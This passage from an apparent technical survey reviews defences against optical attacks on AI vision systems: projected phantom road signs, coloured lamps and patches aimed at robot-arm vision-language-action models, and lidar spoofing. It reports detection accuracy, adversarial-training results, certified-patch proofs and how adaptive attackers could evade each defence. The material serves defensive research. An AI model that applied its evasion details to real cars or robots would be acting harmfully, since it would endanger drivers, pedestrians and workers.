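### Telling a picture from an object

Nassi and colleagues built GhostBusters, a phantom detector that needs only the camera. It runs four small networks on each road sign the car's software detects.

| Network | What it receives | What can reveal a phantom |
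|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign blanked out | A place where no sign belongs, such as the middle of the road |
| Surface | The sign in full colour | Leaves or bricks showing through |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel in the sign | More light than a real sign would reflect |
| Depth | The apparent motion of each part of the picture as the car drives | A scene that moves like a single flat surface |

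In GhostBusters, a fifth network combines the outputs of the other four. The full system detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms on the test images, while a single network trained on the same task detected 97.6%. When placed behind seven road-sign detectors, GhostBusters cut the average success rate of phantom attacks from about 90% to under 1%. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

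The test was fairly close to the training conditions. The team filmed real signs on city streets at night and phantoms projected onto nine surfaces, then used 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing, so similar frames from one drive could appear in both sets. The phantoms were all projected signs, so the results do not cover pedestrians or billboards. The test produced no false alarms, but it used only 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, the true false alarm rate could still be about 1 in 1,700.

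Nassi's team also attacked GhostBusters with eight standard white-box methods. The combined detector resisted them much better than any of its four networks did alone. An attacker with a projector has less freedom than one using these digital methods, because light on a wall cannot change what surrounds the sign or how the wall appears to move. But real signs are flat too, so the depth network helps least with signs, the objects used in the test. If an attacker found a smooth surface where a sign would be plausible, the light network would be the main obstacle.

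GhostBusters also leaves the car with a decision. Ignoring a doubtful speed-limit sign is fairly safe, but ignoring a doubtful pedestrian is not.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. At each step, the program looks for a perturbation that increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to reduce the error despite it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

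$\Delta$ is the set of perturbations that the program may use, and the other symbols mean the same as in the one-step recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues. The model learns to withstand changes like those in $\Delta$ but may remain vulnerable to others.

Lovisotto's team trained new versions of its two sign classifiers with the one-step method, then tested them on the videos of projected patterns. The table shows the share of frames in which each classifier did not recognise the stop sign.

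| Ambient light | Gtsrb-CNN, original | Gtsrb-CNN, retrained | Lisa-CNN, original | Lisa-CNN, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 99.96% | 20.23% | 100% | 0.06% |
| 300 lux | 56.51% | 48.18% | 99.81% | 0% |
| 600 lux | 12.79% | 10.91% | 69.05% | 0.04% |

The defence reduced accuracy on ordinary signs by 0.39 percentage points for Gtsrb-CNN (98.47% to 98.08%) and 0.35 for Lisa-CNN (95.90% to 95.55%). Gtsrb-CNN therefore made about a quarter more mistakes on these signs.

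The protection is probably weaker than it appears in the table. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that they tested an adaptive defender but not an adaptive attacker, because the patterns in the videos targeted the original networks. An attacker with a copy of the retrained network could compute new patterns.

The comparison also lacks a control. The team trained the new networks from scratch, and a pattern made for one network often fails on another, even an undefended one. At 120 lux, patterns made for Lisa-CNN fooled the original Gtsrb-CNN in only 6.8% of frames. Some of the improvement may therefore come from replacing the network rather than from the defence. Another result suggests that the defence itself also helps. At 120 lux, patterns made for Gtsrb-CNN fooled the original Lisa-CNN in 51.4% of frames and the retrained one in none.

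Another defence, which randomly resizes and pads each image before classification, raised SLAP's attack success rate on Gtsrb-CNN at 600 lux from 12.8% to 51.4%. SLAP's patterns already work at many sizes and positions, so small random shifts do little to them, but the shifts made the classifiers less accurate.

Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to robot arms in *Phantom Menace*. They fine-tuned their four VLAs on data in which 30% of the examples contained a simulated camera attack of a randomly chosen type (out of six) and strength. The table shows OpenVLA's task success rate under medium-strength attacks, averaged over the four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks.

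| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 73.7% |
| Blur caused by ultrasound | 0.1% | 44.4% |
| Coloured stripes from a laser | 24.4% | 68.2% |
| Projected picture | 42.5% | 45.2% |

Of the six attacks, the defence helped least against projection. OpenVLA's success rate under projection rose from 59.4% to 66.2% on the Spatial tasks but fell from 14.0% to 11.8% on the long ones. This may be because a projected picture can hide or resemble objects that matter to the task, while blur distorts every image in a similar way. The other three models had little to gain because medium projection had barely affected them in simulation.

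These tests used the same semi-transparent overlay that had greatly understated the effect of a real projector on three of the four models. Lu's team did not report testing the retrained models on the real arm or with attacks designed against them.

Training has worked better against printed patches. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, retrained OpenVLA's visual encoder to keep the model's attention on the gripper and the objects in the task. This raised the success rate on a real arm from 23% to 65% under a patch designed to draw that attention away, with 100 trials per condition. The method adds no computing time when the robot runs. It may not be enough against a coloured lamp, which changes the appearance of the gripper and objects themselves.

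Another defence is to repair the image before the model receives it. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to do this for electronic noise, dead pixels and dirt on the lens. In simulation, it kept task success close to normal even when the images were badly corrupted. Projected light would be harder to remove because it lies on the objects and looks like part of the scene.

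### When a model learns to ignore colour

An obvious defence against coloured lamps is to vary the colours in the training images. Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on images with large random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. In simulation, this seemed to remove almost all of the lamp's effect. Under the optimised lamp, which had reduced the original model's success rate to zero, the retrained model completed 78.8% of the Spatial tasks, about as many as in normal light.

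The simulated tasks rarely require colour, and the retrained model had learned to ignore it. When the team removed all colour from the images, the retrained model still completed 90.5% of the Object tasks, compared with 10.0% for the original model.

When the team asked the retrained model to pick up either a red or a blue ball with a real robot arm, it often took the wrong one. ChromaGuard, the team's own method, varies every aspect of colour except hue during training, so red can become darker, paler or more vivid but never blue.

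| Model | Training | Success, normal light | Success, coloured lamp | Wrong ball, as a share of failures in normal light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Original | 78.8% | 21.3% | 11.8% |
| SmolVLA | All colours varied | 48.8% | 37.5% | 90.2% |
| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Original | 47.5% | 18.8% | 83.3% |
| π0.5 | All colours varied | 40.0% | 47.5% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | ChromaGuard | 51.3% | 55.0% | 100% |

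For SmolVLA, ChromaGuard improved performance in both kinds of light. The π0.5 results are much weaker than they first appear, because in normal light the arm with ChromaGuard always completed the movement but chose the correct ball only about half the time, about as often as random choice would. ChromaGuard made π0.5's movements more reliable under the lamp but did not teach it to tell the balls apart. Watanabe's team suspects that this weakness comes from the model's original training.

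In a harder test with red and pink objects, which differ little in hue, SmolVLA with ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials in normal light and 72.5% under the lamp. All its failures under the lamp were wrong choices.

The range of variation seems to matter a good deal. With narrower changes in brightness and saturation, SmolVLA's success rate under the lamp on the red-and-blue task was only 45.0%. Using the wide range adds no significant computing time.

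The team did not test light that changes during a task or an attacker who adapts to the robot's responses. ChromaGuard has not yet been tested against a projected pattern.

### What a proof can cover

The evidence for all the defences so far comes from tests against particular attacks. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead prove a result that holds for every patch up to a certain size, whatever it looks like and however much the attacker knows.

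Their method blanks out parts of the image with square masks. If a mask is $M$ pixels wide and the masks are $s$ pixels apart, at least one of them completely hides any patch up to

$$P = M - s + 1$$

pixels wide. Masks 75 pixels wide and 38 pixels apart, for example, cover every patch of up to 38 pixels. The defender does not know which mask hides the patch, so the program checks them all:

1. It applies one mask, $i$, and records the movement $A_i$ that the model produces.
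2. It keeps that mask in place, adds every possible second mask $j$ in turn, and records each movement $A_{i,j}$.
3. If all of these movements are close enough to $A_i$, the robot carries out $A_i$, and the program marks the step as certified.
4. Otherwise, the program tries another first mask. If none passes, the robot carries out the movement with the best score, without a certificate.

One of the second masks, $j^*$, must have hidden the patch. With that mask in place, the image is the same as it would have been without an attack, and so is the model's movement. For every certified step, therefore,

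$$d(A_{i,j^*}, A_i) \le \tau\,(Q_{i,j^*}+\epsilon)$$

The distance $d$ measures how much two movements differ. $Q$ is close to the largest difference that a given pair of masks usually causes in undisturbed runs. The tolerance $\tau$ also comes from undisturbed runs. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero elsewhere in the method.

The proof guarantees that the robot's movement is close to one that the patch did not influence, but not that the movement is right or that the robot completes its task. To guarantee that the robot completes its task, the team has to assume that it succeeds whenever all its movements are this close.

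In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT with the defence completed 94% of its tasks under patch attacks, all of them fully certified. For π0, the figures were 83.5% completed and 61.8% fully certified. On a real arm, π0.5 completed nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with both a patch and the defence. Only three of those six had a certificate for every step, and the difference between four and six successes could easily be chance.

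Certifying a single decision takes many runs of the model. With an 8 by 8 grid of masks, one of the settings in the study, even the quickest approval takes 66 runs, and the slowest case could take more than 4,000. The main results also use a setting that guarantees certificates for only half of undisturbed runs. Guaranteeing them for a larger share would require a larger tolerance, which would weaken each certificate.

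The proof does not cover most of the light attacks in the published experiments, because it requires everything outside one connected, bounded region to stay exactly the same. A coloured lamp alters nearly the whole image, and SPAA's pattern spreads across the scene, so no small mask can hide either. Even a small projected spot can break the requirement, since stray light and automatic exposure can change the pixels around it. The spot also grows in a gripper camera's image as the arm approaches, so it can exceed the size limit. A 38-pixel square covers about 3% of an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for these models.

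### Checking one sensor against another

A second sensor helps most when the attacker's light cannot reach it or does not affect it. Two ordinary cameras do not meet this condition. Lu's team attributed some models' resistance in simulation to extra cameras, but on the real arm, a projector aimed at the table disturbed what both cameras recorded.

Running several different models on one camera can still fail as a defence, because a single projection can fool several classifiers, as Li and colleagues showed. Each added model also needs its own computing time.

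Depth sensors and lidar are more independent of the colour camera. On a robot arm, a depth camera with its own infrared light could confirm that a cup is still on the table when a coloured lamp has changed the cup's appearance, but it would not show whether the cup is red or blue. On the road, lidar would expose a projected pedestrian but not necessarily a flat sign.

Thermal cameras detect emitted heat. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) suggests using them to check for false lidar objects created with mirrors. They could also expose a projected pedestrian, which has no body heat. The check becomes less reliable when the surroundings are about as warm as a person.

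The rule for handling disagreement between sensors matters as much as the extra sensor. *Seeing is Deceiving* gives the example of a real obstacle in the dark, which lidar detects and the camera does not. Software that discards every object not confirmed by both sensors would drive into it. Accepting an object from either sensor would avoid this, but the software would then brake for phantoms. A sensible compromise might be to slow down when the sensors disagree, although this would also mean slowing down for many harmless errors.

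One defence in Shen's review compares lidar detections with those of a pair of cameras. It still worked when the researchers attacked both sensors at once, but it could not process data as fast as the sensors delivered it. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes a coordinated attack that would make a camera and a lidar report the same false object. The attacker would have to estimate the relative position of the two sensors and synchronise the false signals to within tens of milliseconds. The attack is only a concept, but it suggests that adding a second sensor makes attacks harder without ruling them out.

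*MirrorGuard* (2026), a defence against mirror attacks on lidar, is a good example of testing with an adaptive attacker. It detects false objects partly by their brightness, because an object seen in a mirror returns a much weaker signal than a real object at the same distance. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew this and could make the false object about twice as bright. The brightness test still caught it in all 18 simulated drives, as early as it did without the added brightness.

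Comparing images over time takes little computation and catches some attacks. A "pedestrian" that crosses the scene at the speed of a car is probably not real, and a sign that appears in mid-air for half a second is suspicious. But a steady pattern projected onto a real stop sign moves through the image exactly as the sign does, so a check on movement would miss it.

### Controlling the light and limiting the robot

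In a factory or laboratory, the simplest defence may be to control the light. SLAP mostly failed on three of its four networks once the projector's share of the light fell to 57%. Reducing a 2,000-lumen projector to that share on one square metre of workbench would take 1,500 lux of room light, about three times the level in an ordinary office. A screen or cover around the bench would cost less and would block a projector outside it, but not one an insider had placed inside.

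Industrial cameras can also use a narrow band of light, with a filter that blocks everything else. Light from a projector that doesn't emit in that band would then be nearly invisible to the robot. However, the robot would lose colour, and a model like the original SmolVLA would need retraining to work without it.

Limits on speed, force and working area do not depend on the camera, so light cannot disable them. If an arm moves at 25 centimetres per second and carries out 1.7 seconds of movement before its model processes a new image, one bad image can send it about 42 centimetres in the wrong direction. At 10 centimetres per second, the distance falls to 17 centimetres and a collision has less than a sixth of the energy, but every task takes two and a half times as long. A boundary around the working area would have stopped the largest errors in the FLARE simulations, where the gripper strayed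 more than a metre. None of these limits would stop an arm from picking up the wrong medicine bottle.

Cars have similar backups in emergency braking and the driver. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) tested an attack on camera-based adaptive cruise control with both active, and found that drivers and basic safety features were important in preventing harm. These backups help much more when an attack hides a real obstacle than when it creates a phantom one, because braking for a phantom may itself be dangerous.
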